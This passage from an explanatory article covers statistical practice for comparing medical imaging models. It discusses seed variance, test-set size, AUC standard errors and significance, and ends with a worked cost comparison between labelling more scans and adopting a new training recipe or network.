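*Deep Learning-Based Diffusion MRI Tractography* (2025), which traced nerve pathways in brain scans, compared a model trained on 20 people from six sites with one trained on 20 people from a single site. The six-site model had a slightly higher average Dice score, 0.645 compared with 0.627. Its advantage was about the same at the five sites missing from the single-site model's training data (0.018) as at the site included in it (0.017), which suggests that the benefit didn't come from matching the test sites. The 20 people from six sites may simply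 have been a better sample. A single draw can't rule that out, so the hospital team should draw sets A, B and C several times.

The experiment should also repeat the comparison with fewer local scans, because a result at 2,500 scans might not hold at 500. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), pooling records from several hospitals was only modestly better than using one hospital's complete dataset, and it helped most clearly when local records were scarce.

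### Differences between training runs

Training the same network twice on the same cases gives two different models, because chance affects the starting weights, the order of the cases and the augmentation. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much variance each source of chance causes. On five tasks, one of them biomedical, they varied one source at a time and trained 200 times for each. The choice of cases caused the most variance. The starting weights usually caused less than half as much, and repeating the tuning caused about as much as the starting weights.

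Many studies repeat training but vary only the starting weights. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the average of such runs, however many there are, is at best about as precise as the average of two fully independent runs. Varying everything except the tuning gave an average as precise as one from between two and 100 independent runs, depending on the task, and 100 runs took 21 hours instead of the 1,070 needed for fully independent ones. The protocol therefore changes the subset and the seed together instead of running many seeds on one subset.

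Several recent medical studies use the variation between random seeds to decide which gains to accept. *Nanopath* (2026), which compares recipes for pathology models, trained two recipes with three seeds each, found a typical standard deviation of 0.0017 and set a minimum improvement of 0.004. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) required in advance that a gain in accuracy exceed 0.0045, its estimate of seed noise, and be positive for all three seeds. Neither of its two new ways of combining networks met this requirement, because both were less accurate on average than a simple equal vote.

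The second condition is weak on its own, because a change that makes no difference has a one in eight chance of coming out ahead on all three seeds if you run three, and a one in 32 chance on all five if you run five. The first condition accounts only for training noise, not the variation that comes from the choice of test images. With 656 test images and an accuracy of about 0.91, that variation gives each model's accuracy a standard error of about 0.011, more than twice the threshold.

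Other studies also cover only one source of uncertainty. *Rethinking Diffusion Segmentation* (2026) compares versions of a network over ten matched seeds and calculates an interval for the average difference, but uses one fixed test set. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) trains its deep networks with three seeds but runs its significance tests on only one of them. The bootstrap described above covers both patients and runs, though five chains give only a rough estimate of the variation between runs.

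*Progressive Growing of Patch Size* (2025) offers a simple way to show how much the result of a single run depends on luck. The researchers trained a segmentation network five times with each of three strategies, then counted how often each strategy won across the 125 possible combinations of one run from each. If the new network wins in only 70 of the hospital team's 125 combinations, a team that trained each model once could easily have chosen the wrong one.

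Bouthillier and colleagues propose a similar rule for comparing two methods. They pair the runs and calculate an interval for the proportion of pairs in which the new method wins. The new method counts as better if the interval's lower limit is above 0.5 and its upper limit is above 0.75. In simulations with 50 runs of each method, this rule missed about 30% of real improvements and wrongly accepted about 5% of changes that brought no real improvement. Comparing single runs missed about 75% and wrongly accepted about 10%. The rule measures how consistently a method wins but not by how much, so a team still needs to set its own minimum gain.

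### How many test patients the comparison needs

More seeds can't make up for a small test set. Suppose it has 200 positive and 1,800 negative patients, and the AUC is 0.85. By a standard formula, the standard error is about 0.017. Testing both models on the same patients cancels some of this error. If the two estimates have a correlation r, the standard error of the difference is

SE of difference = SE × √(2(1 − r))

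With r = 0.9, the standard error of the difference in AUC is about 0.008, so the 95% interval is the measured gain plus or minus 0.015. A true gain of 0.01 would reach significance only about one time in four. Variation between training runs increases the standard error slightly. If retraining changes the AUC with a standard deviation of 0.005, the standard error is 0.0105 with one run of each model and 0.0084 with five, and more runs cannot bring it below 0.008.

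To detect a gain of 0.01 four times in five, the team would need nearly five times as many patients, about 9,500. But about 97% of the uncertainty comes from the 200 positive patients, so a test set with 1,000 positive and 1,800 negative patients would do almost as well. The AUC doesn't depend on how common the disease is, so the team can add positive patients without biasing it, provided they resemble ordinary positive ones. If the team finds them by searching reports for the word "tumour", it may collect mostly obvious cases. The team also needs an ordinary sample to check calibration, and patients in the test set can't be used for training.

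Repeated splits can also reduce the uncertainty. Eve and colleagues compared cross-validation with a single split and calculated how much larger the single test set would have to be to match its precision. An older approximation suggests that more than about five splits add little when each test portion holds a fifth of the data. On real data, however, 20 splits sometimes gave a score as precise as one from a single test set about 11 times as large. That was the best case, and it applies to the score of one method, not to the difference between two. But even matching a test set four times as large would halve the standard error. The hospital team could use repeated splits of its development data to compare the models and keep the locked test sets for a final check. Repeated splits can't replace the external set, because they add no patients from other hospitals.

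A very small test set can keep a real difference from reaching statistical significance, while a very large one can make a tiny difference significant. *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (2026) ranked methods on two datasets, one with five test patients and the other with 200 test cases. With five patients, a common rank-based test can't give a p-value below 0.0625 even if one method does better on every patient, and the researchers treated the leading methods as tied. With 200 cases, tiny differences became significant, so the researchers also reported the size of each difference. A significant gain may still be smaller than the minimum gain the team wrote down at the start.

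Many published claims would fail these checks. Christodoulou and colleagues took the papers from their survey that reported enough detail, 43 on classification and 131 on segmentation, and estimated the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the top-ranked one. That probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It was above 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. The segmentation claims were better supported, even though the median test set had only 62 images, because an outline gives far more information per image than a single right or wrong answer.

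The classification figures may be somewhat too high. The papers didn't report how often two models were both right about the same image, so the researchers assumed 67%, a typical value from other data. That is impossible for models with accuracies of 0.91 and 0.90, which must both be right on at least 81% of images. In such cases the researchers used the lowest possible value, which implies that the two models never make a mistake on the same image, but real networks often fail on the same difficult images. With 500 test images, the probability of a false claim for this pair would be about 30% under their assumption and about 20% if both models were right on 87% of images, so a lead of 0.01 is weak evidence in either case.

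### A worked decision

Suppose the hospital team has 1,000 positive and 1,800 negative patients in its internal test set and got the results in the table above. A specialist costs $225 an hour and needs four minutes per scan, so each label costs $15. The new recipe would cost $10,000 in engineering, and the new recipe and network together would cost $40,000.

The team also tested label correction. After specialists rechecked the 313 most suspicious labels in one subset of 1,250 scans, the current network's AUC rose from 0.741 to 0.755. On that network's learning curve, the same gain would take 1.34 times as many scans. If this factor holds at 5,000 scans, rechecking 1,250 labels, costing $18,750, would raise AUC as much as adding about 1,700 new scans.

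| Option | Cost | Gain in AUC at 5,000 scans | Gain per $10,000 | New scans for the same gain | Cost of those scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label 5,000 more scans | $75,000 | 0.019 (forecast) | 0.0025 | 5,000 | $75,000 |
| New recipe | $10,000 | 0.004 | 0.0040 | 700 | $10,500 |
| New recipe and network | $40,000 | 0.012 | 0.0030 | 2,500 | $37,500 |
| Correct labels | $18,750 | 0.009 (forecast) | 0.0048 | 1,700 | $25,500 |

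Comparing the cost of equal gains is fairer than comparing gain per dollar, because the first scans the team buys help more than the last, and the team doesn't have to buy all 5,000. The new recipe and network look better than labelling by gain per dollar, but the team could get the same 0.012 from 2,500 scans for $37,500, slightly less than the engineering would cost. The two options break even at $16 a scan.

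The difference is too small to settle the choice. The gain of 0.012 has a 95% interval of about 0.004 to 0.020, so the new recipe and network could be worth from 700 to 5,300 scans, or $10,000 to $79,000. The estimate for label correction is also uncertain because it comes from one subset. Label correction still looks like the best first purchase, because it is fairly cheap and corrected labels will help train whichever network the team uses later. The new recipe costs about the same as the scans it replaces, but the new network needs it anyway. The team could buy label correction and the new recipe for $28,750, repeat the experiment at the two largest training sizes, and then choose between the new network and more scans.

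The external test could change the decision. Suppose that at a second hospital the last doubling of the training set added only 0.006 to the AUC, while the new recipe and network added 0.010. Matching the 0.010 gain with scans from the team's own archive would take at least 1.7 doublings, or about 11,000 more scans at a cost of more than $160,000. The team can still follow the internal results if it is building the model only for its own hospital. If it plans to sell the model to other hospitals, it should pay for the new network before labelling any more of its own archive.
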